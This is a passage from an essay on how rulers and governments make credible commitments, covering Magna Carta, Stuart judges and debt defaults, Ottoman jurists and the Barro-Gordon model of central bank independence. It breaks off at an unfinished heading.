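Under clause 61 of Magna Carta, the barons would elect 25 of their number. Anyone who thought that the king or his officials had broken the charter could complain to four of them, who would ask the king to put things right. If he did not do so within 40 days, the 25 could seize his castles, lands and possessions until they were satisfied, though they had to spare him and his family. The 25 decided by majority if they disagreed. The barons could therefore both interpret and enforce the charter. To limit bias, a baron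 with a similar claim of his own had to step aside when they ruled on unjust fines.

John also promised never to obtain a release from the charter, and agreed that any release would be void. Within weeks he asked Pope Innocent III for one. Innocent annulled the charter in August, saying the barons had forced John to accept it. John had made the Pope his feudal overlord two years earlier, and Innocent did not consider himself bound by a promise between the king and his subjects. The ban on repeal therefore did little to protect the charter, because someone outside the agreement could lift it.

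Clause 61 might have failed even without the Pope. The 25 barons were mostly John's enemies, so he had no reason to regard them as fair judges, and their only means of enforcement was close to civil war. War broke out again that autumn. After John died in 1216, the regents for his young son reissued the charter to win support but left out clause 61, which the *Full-text translation of the 1215 edition of Magna Carta* marks as one of the clauses missing from every later version. The rest of the charter lasted partly because kings needed money. In 1225, Henry III confirmed it in return for a tax.

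### Judges who served at the king's pleasure

In the Case of Prohibitions (1607), James I claimed that he could take cases away from his judges and decide them himself, because they were only his delegates. Sir Edward Coke, one of the chief justices, replied that the king could not personally judge any case. He argued that legal decisions required an "artificial" reason that came from long study, which the king lacked, however intelligent he was. Coke wrote the best-known account of this exchange himself, and he sounds much more submissive in other reports.

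James could remove Coke without winning the argument. In 1616 he ordered the judges to halt a case that touched on his powers until they had spoken to him. The others gave way, but Coke would promise only to do what was fit for a judge to do. James dismissed him later that year. A historian quoted in *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), an influential study of how England learned to restrain its kings, says this was the first dismissal of a judge in over thirty years. James's successor, Charles I, removed another three senior judges. North and Weingast add that when the ordinary courts ruled against the Crown, the king could often win in the Star Chamber, a court made up largely of his own councillors.

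In the Ship Money case (1637), such judges had to rule on a tax the king wanted. Kings had traditionally made coastal areas provide ships, or money for ships, in an emergency. Charles extended the charge to inland counties in peacetime, without asking Parliament. When he asked the judges, they said that he could do this when the kingdom was in danger, and that he alone could decide whether it was. John Hampden, a landowner, refused to pay, and the twelve judges who heard his case found for the Crown by seven to five.

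The king still needed Parliament's consent for taxes in normal times. But he could avoid asking for it by declaring an emergency, and after this decision nobody else could question whether there was one.

It is harder to say how much the threat of dismissal affected the vote. Five judges opposed the king even though he could have removed them, and some of the seven who sided with him may have sincerely agreed with him. But the vote was so close that fear could have changed the result by swaying only two judges.

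### Loans that the Crown did not repay

James I and Charles I treated their lenders in much the same way. In 1617 James borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year ended he paid the interest, refused to repay the loan and demanded that the lenders renew it. They "agreed" to renew it each year for the next several years, during which he paid no interest. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent without their consent, and it did not repay them until 1628.

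The Crown broke or evaded other promises too. James sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He later sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1624 Parliament prohibited the Crown from selling monopolies over existing trades, but the king found ways round it. In 1640 Charles's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety, and bankrupted many of them.

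Fear of losing their credit did little to restrain kings whose thrones were at risk, and North and Weingast point out that wars were frequent and increasingly expensive. Charles could also force people to lend. In 1626 he imprisoned some of the leading people who refused, or had them pressed into service abroad.

### Reforms that a king could undo

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, shortly before the civil war. That year Charles I also agreed to appoint judges "during good behaviour", meaning they kept their posts unless they did something seriously wrong. The usual alternative was appointment "during pleasure", which let the king dismiss a judge whenever he liked.

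Some earlier judges had also had security of tenure. *Judicial Tenure and the Slowing of Legal Development in England, 1600-1800* (Murrell, 2017) shows that for most of the seventeenth century some judges were appointed "during good behaviour", which protected their tenure, and others "during pleasure", which let the king dismiss them at will. Both kinds sometimes sat in the same court. Kings chose which terms to grant and generally respected them. Charles II appointed judges during good behaviour after Parliament restored the monarchy in 1660, but returned to appointing them during pleasure in 1672. His brother James II removed twelve judges in four years, mainly because they would not accept that he could exempt individuals from the law.

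The later Stuarts also changed the membership of Parliament, which was supposed to restrain them. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many towns and used them to take the vote away from much of the Whig party, its main opposition. Only one of the 104 members these towns then returned was a Whig. North and Weingast think the Crown might have escaped nearly all restraint in this way if James II had not then turned on his own supporters, who joined the opposition and helped to overthrow him in the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

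### The Stop of the Exchequer and the Bankers' Case

One dispute from this period tested whether a court could make the Crown pay its debts. In 1672 Charles II ordered his treasury, the Exchequer, to stop repaying certain loans, an act known as the Stop of the Exchequer. The debt came to more than a million pounds, much of it owed to London goldsmiths who acted as bankers. He later granted them regular payments instead, but those also stopped in 1683.

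According to *The Value of Judicial Independence* (Klerman and Mahoney, 2003), people to whom the king owed money traditionally had to petition him. He then decided what to do as a favour, and the judges only advised him. After the Revolution, the bankers instead sued in the Court of Exchequer, whose judges would have to order payment if the claim was good. Treasury officials who disobeyed would be personally liable.

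The bankers won in 1692, and the government appealed. Most of the judges who advised on the appeal thought the bankers should win again. Lord Somers, who presided as head of the legal system and served at the king's pleasure, overruled them in 1696. He held that the bankers should rely on "the honour and justice of the crown", although the crown had already failed them twice. The bankers appealed to the House of Lords, which decided in their favour in January 1700.

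The ruling established that a court could hold the Crown to its debts, but it came 28 years after the Stop, and the bankers still depended on Parliament to pay them. Parliament eventually settled the debt for about half its value. Klerman and Mahoney were unsure whether the ruling covered loans that Parliament had authorised, which by then included most new government borrowing. If it did not, the ruling mattered mainly for old debts.

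Investors do not seem to have thought the case very important. Share prices fell by about 2 per cent in the week when Somers first gave his opinion and rose by 0.3 per cent around the Lords' decision, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. But investors may have guessed the results in advance, since lawyers had argued the appeal three years before Somers gave his opinion.

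### North and Weingast's explanation

North and Weingast argue that the settlement after 1688 succeeded because it made the king dependent on people who would lose money if he broke his word. He could no longer make law by proclamation or raise taxes without Parliament, and Parliament gained the right to audit his spending. He also needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented wealthy people, including many of his lenders.

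Parliament also changed how the government borrowed. For each new long-term loan it set aside a particular tax to pay the interest, so the king could not decide each year whether lenders would get their money. In 1694 it invited the lenders of a large new loan to form the Bank of England. The Bank handled the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government stopped paying interest to the Bank, the Bank would have to stop its own payments, and the government would not get its next loan.

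The king also had good reasons to accept the arrangement. Parliament had removed two kings in fifty years and could remove another. In return for accepting new limits on his power, William III received enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France, so he had less need than the Stuarts to seize his subjects' wealth.

North and Weingast give several reasons why Parliament did not behave as badly as the kings it had restrained. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could approve it, so neither could easily reward its friends without the other. A large assembly contains conflicting interests, which makes favours hard to arrange. The king's old administrative machinery no longer existed, and many people would have opposed rebuilding it. The courts could also resist interference with property.

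Their main evidence is that investors became willing to lend the government far more money after the Revolution, and it borrowed more than it ever had before. On the eve of the Revolution, the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at between 6 and 30 per cent, while Holland was borrowing £5 million for the long term at 4 per cent.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on a long-term loan at about that time |
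|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | No comparable loan |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1710 | £21.4 million | 6.25% (1707) |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% (1731) |

Government debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national income to about 40 per cent in nine years. The interest rate fell from 14 per cent on the first long-term loans in 1693 and 1694, although rates normally rise when a borrower wants much more money. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see the government as much less likely to cheat them.

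### Judges gained secure tenure later

North and Weingast include independent judges among the changes that made this possible, but the timing does not fit well. A provision for secure judicial tenure was dropped from the Bill of Rights of 1689 before Parliament passed it, and William blocked later attempts to require such tenure by law. He did appoint his own judges to serve during good behaviour, but he could have gone back to the old practice, as Charles II had.

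Parliament succeeded only with the Act of Settlement in 1701. Its main purpose was to ensure that a Protestant inherited the throne, and the king wanted that badly enough to accept a clause on judges that he disliked. The Act required that judges hold office during good behaviour and receive fixed salaries, and it allowed a judge to be removed if both Houses of Parliament asked.

Even then, the clause took effect only when Queen Anne died in 1714. Every judge's appointment also ended when the monarch died, and the new monarch could decline to renew it. Anne, George I and George II all dropped some of their predecessors' judges, and Parliament did not change this rule until 1761. The Lord Chancellor never had secure tenure, although he controlled many of the other judges' working conditions. Murrell mentions that an unpopular judge might be assigned to hear cases in Wales.

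The statutory protection of judges therefore cannot explain the borrowing of the 1690s. William's voluntary appointments could have helped, but lenders who relied on them were trusting him to continue a practice he refused to make compulsory.

### Whether interest rates fell because of the Revolution

Critics have also questioned whether the Revolution made borrowing cheaper. *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* (Sussman 2022) uses the account books of the Corporation of London, the City's government, to measure what a borrower other than the Crown paid before 1688. The Corporation's interest rate fell by 3.5 percentage points over the century, in parallel with rates in Amsterdam, and briefly reached 4 per cent in 1680. Borrowing in London was therefore already getting cheaper before the Revolution.

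London's rates then diverged from Amsterdam's after the Revolution and did not converge again until the 1730s. Sussman and Yishay Yafeh had already found in 2006 that interest rates rose for more than three decades after 1688. North and Weingast found falling rates from a different starting point, the 14 per cent that the government paid in the middle of a war. The later fall looks much less impressive beside the 4 or 5 per cent that good private borrowers had been paying in London in the 1680s. England was at war with France for most of the years from 1689 to 1713, which would have pushed up rates under any constitution.

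In 1996, Gregory Clark tested whether the Revolution had made property safer across the economy. If it had, people should have paid more for land relative to its rent, because they ran less risk of losing it. According to Klerman and Mahoney's summary, he found that land prices, rents and returns changed little around 1688. This is good evidence that private property in general did not suddenly become more secure, but weaker evidence about the safety of government debt, since a king who defaults on his bankers may leave most landowners alone.

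These results damage the argument about interest rates more than the argument about the amount of debt. Lenders gave the government about sixteen times as much credit in 1697 as in 1688. They must have expected repayment, but they may have trusted the new taxes more than the new constitution. Several historians whom Sussman cites stress that the state became much better at collecting tax.

According to Klerman and Mahoney, David Stasavage argued in 2003 that government finances depended more on an alliance between some of the Whigs and the "moneyed interest", people whose wealth was in finance, than on the formal changes of 1688. Parliament could default on the debt whenever a majority wanted to. Lenders were safe while their sympathizers held the majority, but a Parliament full of landowners who resented being taxed to pay financiers might have treated them differently.

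This fits the timing fairly well. Parliament gained its main powers over money soon after the Revolution, but the Whigs did not dominate it securely until after 1714, and the cheapest loans came later still. Peace could also explain the timing. North and Weingast offer a third explanation, that lenders needed time to learn that the new arrangements worked. Rates would fall gradually after 1713 under all three explanations, so the fall does not show which is right.

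### What shareholders thought secure judges were worth

Klerman and Mahoney tried to isolate the effect of judges by looking at share prices around important events. For 1701 they had prices for four companies, including the Bank of England and two rival East India companies. They treated the average daily return over the previous 100 days as normal and measured how far returns departed from it in the three days around each event.

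On 11 March 1701, the House of Commons began drafting the clause on judges' tenure, which nobody seems to have expected, and share prices rose about 9 per cent more than normal. On 10 May, the king's allies tried to delete the clause, and the House made it harder to remove a judge who favoured the king. Prices fell by about 9 per cent. Both price changes are statistically significant, and a later version of the study, Klerman and Mahoney (2005), reached the same conclusion about the tenure law.

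The effect could be larger than it looks, because the clause would not apply until Anne died, which happened 13 years later. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a benefit that arrives in 13 years is worth 53 per cent as much as the same benefit now, so a 9 per cent rise implies that investors valued secure judges at about 17 per cent of the companies' worth. That calculation assumes that investors guessed roughly when Anne, then 36 and in poor health, would die.

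A 17 per cent gain is hard to believe for a clause that mostly confirmed what William was already doing. The Commons also drafted several more limits on the Crown on 10 and 11 March, including a requirement for Parliament's consent to some foreign wars. Klerman and Mahoney argue that these limits would have worried investors by making the king more likely to reject the whole Act, but this is a guess about what investors thought. By May there was also a serious risk of war with France, and prices were swinging widely. Most of the fall, almost 6 percentage points, came on 9 May, the day before the attempt to delete the clause. Investors may have heard about the plan early, or they may have been reacting to something else.

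Later reforms give little support for so large an effect. When George III proposed in 1761 that judges should keep their posts after a monarch's death, share prices rose by only 0.8 per cent. He was 22 and healthy, so investors had little reason to care who would choose the judges after him. Prices rose by between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent around three proposals to increase judges' pay. None of the four rises was statistically significant by itself on the main measure.

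Murrell's more basic objection is that share prices measure what investors expected from secure judges, not what those judges later did. Hamilton called tenure during good behaviour "one of the most valuable of the modern improvements" in government, and Murrell tested this with a database of almost 400,000 citations between English cases. He treated frequent citation by later courts as a sign of a decision's quality. He compared judges with and without secure tenure, allowing for their experience and for differences between courts and years.

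Later courts cited the decisions of associate judges with secure tenure much less often than those of associate judges who could lose their jobs. Tenure made no clear difference for chief judges. Murrell suggests that judges without secure tenure worked harder to impress the legal profession, whose leaders advised the king on appointments. He returned to the question in *Did the Independence of Judges Reduce Legal Development in England, 1600–1800?* (2021).

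His results are a useful warning that security can make an official less diligent. But a judge whose decisions are never cited can still refuse to do what the king wants. Coke's dismissal and the Ship Money case concern judges' courage in a few politically important cases, which an average over thousands of citations cannot measure.

### Judges, Parliament or party

Parliament's control of money is the most plausible explanation for the borrowing of the 1690s, because the earmarked taxes and the Bank of England arrived at the same time as the loans. But its effect is hard to separate from that of party politics, since the Whigs and their financial allies helped create those arrangements and were also the most likely to honour them. A better test would be a long period in which their opponents controlled Parliament and had a strong reason to default, but this never happened because the Whigs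 held power for so long after 1714.

The case for judges depends largely on a few days of share trading in 1701, and France is evidence against the idea that secure judges are enough. Klerman and Mahoney (2007) point out that French judges in this period were probably more independent than English ones, because they owned their offices and could leave them to their heirs. The king normally did not choose judges and could not remove them. French kings still kept defaulting on their debts, and France had no parliament with the control over taxation needed to stop them.

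## Caliphs, sultans and the scholars who interpreted the law

English kings and Parliaments wrote much of the law that judges interpreted. Muslim rulers had less control over their states' law, at least in theory, because its most important part, the sharia, came from the Quran and the reported words and conduct of the Prophet Muhammad. Religious scholars, known as the ulama, worked out what these sources required. Some modern writers argue that this arrangement limited the power of the caliphs, who claimed to lead all Muslims as Muhammad's successors, and of the sultans, whose power was mainly military.

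### Feldman, Fukuyama and the comparison with China

In a passage from *The Fall and Rise of the Islamic State* (2008), quoted in Harper's *Six Questions for Noah Feldman* (2008), the Harvard law professor Noah Feldman writes that a ruler's authority was lawful because he commanded what the law required and banned what it prohibited. The scholars decided what the law was. Some were judges whom the ruler appointed. Others were independent jurists who gave opinions, called fatwas, which people were free to ignore but often respected.

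Feldman argues that even a ruler with an army needed the scholars, because his position was insecure. Islamic law did not recognise a hereditary right to rule, so several relatives or generals might claim the throne when a ruler died. The scholars' approval helped a claimant, and they could give it to those who respected the law. *Back to the Future* (Fadel, 2009), a critical review of Feldman's book, describes the scholars as a kind of "reputational intermediary". Feldman adds that the law protected private property and let rulers raise money only through lawful taxes.

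The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a broader argument in *The Origins of Political Order* (2011). According to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Conversation with Francis Fukuyama on the Origins of Political Order* (2011), he traces the rule of law to organised religion, which produced rules whose legitimacy did not depend on the state. Such rules emerged in Christian, Muslim, Hindu and Jewish societies but not in China, which had no independent religious institutions. China developed a capable bureaucracy very early, but Fukuyama thinks it still has little protection against a bad leader. In a newspaper article excerpted in *Francis Fukuyama on Iran and Rule of Law* (2009), he writes that the premodern Middle East had no democracy but did have "something resembling a rule of law".

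Chinese emperors did not write the Confucian classics, which describe how a good ruler behaves, and officials sometimes quoted them to criticise an emperor. But the emperor's government examined candidates on those texts and gave jobs to those who passed. If Fukuyama is right about China, a text that a ruler cannot write does little to restrain him when he controls its interpreters. Fukuyama's argument about Islam therefore depends on how independent the scholars were.

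### The mihna

In 833 the caliph al-Ma'mun ordered his officials to question judges and scholars about whether God had created the Quran or it had always existed. He supported the Mutazilites, a school of theologians who believed that God had created it. The campaign became known as the mihna, or ordeal. By requiring scholars to agree with him, al-Ma'mun claimed the authority to decide what Muslims should believe.

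Most of the scholars gave in. Ahmad ibn Hanbal, an expert on the Prophet's sayings, refused, and the next caliph, al-Mu'tasim, had him flogged. Other scholars went to prison, and a few died. The campaign lasted about eighteen years, until al-Mutawakkil, who became caliph in 847, reversed the policy and then banned it. The official creed that the caliph al-Qadir issued in the eleventh century was close to the views of Ibn Hanbal's followers.

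Ibn Hanbal's case is the best evidence for the scholars' independence. He had no government post to lose, and his reputation grew because he had suffered for his beliefs. The caliphs could dismiss a judge, but they could not make students and ordinary believers respect a different teacher.

However, scholars took part on both sides, and the caliphs' chief judge, Ahmad ibn Abi Du'ad, played a leading role in the persecution. The campaign ended because a new caliph chose to end it, and no court or assembly forced him to. Because the dispute was about theology, it is not evidence of whether scholars could have stopped a caliph from seizing land or imposing an illegal tax.

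Al-Mutawakkil made peace with the scholars, but in 861 he was murdered by soldiers from the Turkish slave army that his predecessor al-Mu'tasim had built up. Soldiers overthrew three of the next four caliphs within nine years.

### Rules that the ruler made himself

Fadel thinks Feldman pays too little attention to the ruler's powers. The sharia required specific punishments for only a few crimes, and it set many public goals without explaining how to achieve them. Jurists therefore accepted that rulers could make additional rules for the public good, a power known as siyasa. The Ottoman sultans, who ruled much of the Middle East and south-eastern Europe, used this power to issue many decrees, called kanun. *Goodbye to the Despot* (2018), another critique of Feldman, describes their empire as a hybrid of many traditions, of which Islamic law was only one.

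In theory, the power to make such rules had limits. Jurists treated the ruler as an agent of the Muslim community, so he had to act for its benefit and could not order anything the sharia prohibited. One medieval jurist, Ibn al-Arabi, concluded that a ruler could not give up a robbery victim's claim to his property, because the ruler represented the community as a whole, not that particular person. Locke later made a similar argument about magistrates. But as Fadel acknowledges, legal doctrine alone cannot show whether rulers obeyed it.

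Rulers also influenced how judges interpreted the sharia. Sunni jurists accepted that scholars could reasonably disagree on many questions, and a sultan could tell his judges which opinion to follow. By the sixteenth century, Ottoman sultans had issued at least 32 orders telling judges to apply opinions that were not standard in the Hanafi school, the empire's official school of law. The sultan was choosing between interpretations that scholars had already developed, and he had no legitimate power to overrule a point on which the sharia was unequivocal, but this choice still gave him a large say in what the law meant in practice.

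There were good reasons to restrict the judges' choice. The fourteenth-century jurist al-Shatibi described jurists who exploited disagreements in the law to help powerful people, relatives and friends. If a judge could pick any respectable opinion in each case, he could favour one side without openly breaking a rule. A sultan who ordered all his judges to follow the same opinion made this harder, but he could still choose the opinion that suited him.

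### The Ottoman chief jurist

The Ottomans brought many scholars into an official hierarchy of judges and professors. The şeyhülislam, or chief jurist, headed it, and his opinions carried the most weight. The sultan appointed him and could dismiss him, so he lacked the security of tenure that English judges eventually gained. *Caliphates and Juntas* (2018), an article on the Ottoman legacy in the Arab world, describes the religious establishment as "firmly subordinated to the state".

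Even so, people who wanted to depose a sultan usually asked the chief jurist to rule that it was lawful. Whether he could safely do so depended heavily on the army. In 1634 Murad IV executed his chief jurist, whom he suspected of plotting against him. In 1648 the janissaries, the sultan's elite infantry, rebelled against Murad's brother Ibrahim with the support of leading officials and scholars. The chief jurist at the time approved Ibrahim's removal and, days later, his execution. The law protected him no better than it had protected the jurist Murad killed, but Ibrahim no longer had soldiers who would obey him.

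The deposition of Abdülaziz in 1876 followed a similar pattern. That May, protests by religious students in Istanbul forced him to appoint a new chief jurist. Less than three weeks later, the new jurist ruled that Abdülaziz could be deposed, and troops under the war minister and his allies surrounded the palace.

Ottoman jurists usually answered questions about an unnamed or imaginary person, often with a single word. In 1876 the chief jurist was asked whether it was lawful to depose a ruler who was mentally disturbed, knew nothing about politics and spent more public money on himself than the nation could bear. He answered yes. Whether Sultan Abdülaziz fitted that description was a harder question, and the people who wanted to remove him had already decided that he did.

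Even rebels with an army behind them asked for rulings, so the rulings must have been useful. A ruling established that officials in the provinces owed obedience to the new sultan, and it helped the rebels answer the charge of treason. But it would have been more useful if the scholars had been willing to refuse their approval to anyone who took power by force. Many Sunni jurists accepted such a ruler, whom the Political Theology Network's *Legitimacy, Revolution and State Formation in Sunni Political Theology* calls a "legitimate" usurper. Their reason was understandable, since the alternative might be civil war, but a general who expected to win could also expect the scholars to recognise him afterwards.

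Senior judges may have had more influence in the seventeenth century. Ottoman law had previously allowed a new sultan to kill his brothers so that they could not challenge him, but by then this was no longer considered legitimate. *Political Legitimacy and the Transformation of the Ottoman Succession*, a conference paper, links the change partly to the upper judiciary's growing political power and compares it to a constitutional amendment. The change made sultans easier to remove, because an adult prince was more often available to replace them.

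### Who paid the scholars

Scholars could be more independent when they did not need the ruler's money. Fadel thinks endowments were critical to scholars' power. A donor could set aside property permanently to support a mosque or school, and the income paid many scholars without going through the government. But rulers and their families founded many of the richest endowments, and Ottoman judges and professors depended on the state for promotion.

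The political scientist Ahmet Kuru argues that the scholars lost their independence as early as the eleventh century, when they allied with the Seljuk state. The historian Vikør (2024) questions this date in *What Has Islam Got to Do With It?*, but agrees that the state eventually came to dominate them, at least in the centre of the Ottoman Empire. If Kuru is right, the balance Feldman admires had largely disappeared centuries before the reforms he blames for destroying it.

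### Codification and the constitution of 1876

In 1839 the Ottoman government began the Tanzimat, a series of reforms to strengthen the empire against its European rivals. Between 1869 and 1876 it published the Mecelle, a code of civil law in 1,851 articles. Judges could now look up the law in a state code instead of searching centuries of scholarly opinions. Some judges in the new courts had no traditional religious education.

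Feldman argues that the codes ended the scholars' role as a check on the ruler. A review in Dissent says that the sharia had once determined whether the state was legitimate, whereas now the state gave the sharia its legitimacy. Feldman thinks that a constitution and an elected parliament could have replaced the scholars, and the empire briefly had both. Abdülhamid II issued a constitution in December 1876, but he dismissed the parliament in February 1878, during a disastrous war with Russia, and did not recall it for thirty years.

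Feldman's explanation resembles Hobbes's argument from revision, since the sultan had freely granted the constitution and so could take it back. But Abdülhamid never formally repealed it. The constitution let him close parliamentary sessions, and when he used that power to keep parliament closed indefinitely, no one could stop him.

Fadel disputes much of this account. The Mecelle's drafters presented the sharia as the empire's fundamental law. They said the sultan could choose a rule only where the sharia was open to interpretation, and only from the opinions of Hanafi jurists. The code also confirmed the sultan's existing power to order judges to follow a particular jurist's opinion, in which case a judgment based on a conflicting opinion would have no effect. This would explain why leading scholars did not resist the code, which Feldman finds puzzling. Traditionally trained jurists also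 staffed many of the new courts.

A code can even restrict the ruler who issues it. Under the older doctrine, the sultan and his officials could, at least in theory, decide case by case what the public interest required. A code made the government state its rules publicly and apply them to everyone, which made it easier to see when an official broke them. *Transitions to the Rule of Law* (Fukuyama, 2010) lists codification among the reasons that law became more firmly established in Western Europe than elsewhere. Fukuyama and Feldman agree that religious law limited rulers, but they draw opposite conclusions about codification.

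Their views are compatible if the effect of a code depends on who can enforce it against the government. A written code might have restrained the sultan more than the scholars' disagreements had if there had been an active parliament or independent courts. Without either, he could amend the code and have his own officials apply it. Fadel also gives more weight to foreign pressure. By the late nineteenth century the empire was losing territory and owed large debts to European creditors. It also could not tax foreigners or prosecute them in its criminal courts. Its leaders disagreed about whether limits on the sultan would help it survive.

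In 1908 a revolt by army officers forced Abdülhamid to restore the constitution. The following April, after a failed uprising against the new government, troops marched on Istanbul. The chief jurist then issued a ruling that accused the sultan of wasting public money and punishing people without legal cause. The ruling let parliament choose between asking him to abdicate and deposing him, and parliament deposed him. An elected body had a real part in this decision, but as in 1648 and 1876, soldiers had already taken control.

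### Other explanations for the limits on rulers

Several scholars doubt that religious law did much to restrain Muslim rulers. The economist Faisal Ahmed describes almost the same bargain as Feldman but reaches the opposite conclusion. *Freedoms Delayed by Timur Kuran*, a book review, summarises his view that the caliph adopted the sharia in return for legitimacy from the clergy, which helped to concentrate power in a dictator's hands. The same review reports David Stasavage's argument that rulers became autocrats where officials could predict harvests accurately and so knew how much tax to demand. Egypt and the empires that ruled the Middle East before Islam already had such governments, and the Muslim conquerors took them over.

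Timur Kuran, the economist whose book the review discusses, puts more blame on Islamic law itself, especially its rules on endowments. An endowment's managers had to follow the founder's instructions, so they could not easily pool its resources with those of other endowments or use them for politics. An endowment might support a scholar for life without helping him organise opposition to the sultan. MERIP's *The New Orientalism and the Democracy Debate* (1993) reports a related argument, that Islamic law did not recognise corporations and so gave scholars and provincial notables no practical basis for acting together. Scholars could act together in a crisis, as they did in the rebellion of 1648, but they had no permanent assembly like the English Parliament that could refuse to approve taxes.

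Blaydes and Chaney (2013) emphasise armies in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*. They compared how long rulers stayed in power in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. The averages were similar in the eighth century, but Christian kings then began to stay in power longer than Muslim sultans, and the gap grew. European kings depended on nobles for soldiers and had to bargain with them. Sultans relied on mamluks, slave soldiers imported from non-Muslim lands, so local notables had less to bargain with. Blaydes and Chaney suggest this may be why the Glorious Revolution happened in England and not in Egypt.

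Their data measure limits on rulers only indirectly, since a king may reign for a long time either because he has made concessions to his nobles or because he has crushed them. The explanation also relies on the idea of feudalism, which historians dispute. *Feudalism as a Contested Concept* discusses this dispute in an otherwise admiring account of the study. The data stop at 1500, so they do not cover the Ottoman depositions.

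Shorter reigns are compatible with Feldman's theory, since scholars had more chances to influence the succession when rulers kept losing power. But soldiers had the same chances, and they could remove a ruler by themselves. For centuries, a new Ottoman sultan was expected to pay the janissaries a bonus when he took the throne.

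## Central banks: handing the decision to someone else

English kings and Ottoman sultans made their own decisions, although others could sometimes refuse to approve them. Many modern governments have given up the decision itself in monetary policy. A central bank controls the supply of a country's money, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate, and it is independent if the government cannot tell it which rate to set. *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (2024) counts only five central banks with significant independence before 1980, those of West Germany, Switzerland, Austria, Denmark and the United States. Many other countries made their central banks independent over the next two decades, a change that *The fallacies of central bank independence* (Forder, 2022) calls an extraordinarily rapid global revolution.

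The best-known argument for central bank independence is that a government can sincerely want low inflation and still be unable to get people to believe its promises. The argument does not assume that politicians are foolish or corrupt.

### Why a good plan can stop being good

For a long time, economists who wanted governments to follow fixed monetary rules had no good answer to the objection that a sensible government could adopt any desirable policy without a rule (Fischer, 1988). Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott answered it in 1977 with the idea of time inconsistency, which arises when the best plan today is one the planner will later have reason to abandon. The Nobel Prize committee treated this as the key insight of their paper when it awarded them the 2004 prize in economics.

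One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. But people foresee that it will want to protect the houses once they are built, so they build anyway, and the government pays for dams it never wanted. The government thinks as clearly after the houses go up as it did before, unlike Ulysses, who expected the Sirens to cloud his judgment.

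Inflation creates a similar problem. Workers and firms set wages for the coming year based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. The government also gains, because inflation reduces the real value of its debt. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) calculated that in 1981, when the US public debt was about $1 trillion, each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. So a government that has persuaded everyone to expect low inflation has a reason to create more inflation than they expect.

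### The problem in numbers

Barro and Gordon describe the government's aims with a formula for its loss in each period, which it wants to make as small as possible:

Loss = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. The first part is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises, and *a* measures how much inflation hurts. The second part is the benefit of surprising people, and *b* measures how valuable a surprise is. Suppose that *a* is 0.5, *b* is 2, inflation is in per cent and each period is a year.

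Once people have fixed their expectations, each extra point of inflation brings the same benefit, *b*, and does extra harm equal to *a* times the current rate. Whatever people expected, the government therefore does best by raising inflation to *b*/*a*, or 4 per cent, where the benefit and the extra harm are equal.

| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
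| People believe a promise of zero inflation, and the government breaks it | 0% | 4% | −4 |
| People believe the promise, and the government keeps it | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Nobody believes the promise, and the government breaks it | 4% | 4% | 4 |
| Nobody believes the promise, and the government keeps it anyway | 4% | 0% | 8 |

The government would do best by breaking a promise that people believe, which gives a loss of −4, or a gain of 4. But people can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent inflation. The government then faces a loss of 4 if it delivers that rate and a loss of 8 if it delivers zero inflation, because wages are now too high for zero inflation and firms lay people off. It chooses 4 per cent, and the country gets the inflation without any of the extra jobs. Everyone would have been better off if the government had been unable to break its promise.

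### How far reputation can bind

A government that expects to be in office for years has another reason to keep its word, because people it has cheated once will be more suspicious next time. Barro and Gordon assume that if the government breaks its promise, people expect 4 per cent inflation for one period and then trust it again.

Whether this is enough depends on how much the government cares about the future. Let δ be the weight it puts on next year compared with this year, and suppose δ is 0.9. If the government breaks a promise of zero inflation, it gains 4 now. Next year it loses 4 instead of 0, but it values that loss at only 3.6 today. The gain is larger, so it will cheat, and people who understand this won't believe the promise. Since δ is always below 1, the later loss always counts for less than the gain, and a promise of zero inflation always fails in this version of the model.

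A less ambitious promise can survive. If the government promises 1 per cent, it gains only 2.25 by cheating, and with a δ of 0.9 the lost trust costs it about 3.4. The lowest inflation it can credibly promise is the rate at which the gain and the cost are equal:

Lowest sustainable inflation = (b/a) × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

With a δ of 0.9 this rate is 0.21 per cent, which is close to ideal. With a δ of 0.5 it is 1.33 per cent, and as δ approaches zero it rises to 4 per cent, the rate with no credible promise. Reputation can therefore replace much of a formal rule, but it is weakest when whoever made the promise is desperate. Barro and Gordon expected governments to care less about the future during wars, and so to print more money. The Stuart kings, who defaulted on their lenders when their thrones were at risk, fit this pattern. An AI company might also fit it if it believes its next model will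 decide the race with its rivals.

The model also works only if the game has no known last period. If everyone knows which period is the last, the government will cheat in it, because it no longer has any trust to protect. People will expect this however the government behaves earlier, so it gains nothing by behaving well in the second-to-last period either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

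The results also depend on how long people stay suspicious. If they withheld their trust for two years instead of one, a government with a δ of 0.9 would value the loss from cheating at 6.84, and it could then credibly promise zero inflation. If they forgave the government at once, no promise of low inflation would be credible. Barro and Gordon admit they have no satisfactory way to say which of these outcomes will occur. People have to share an understanding of what counts as cheating and how to respond, and the model doesn't explain how they reach one.

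### Exceptions for emergencies

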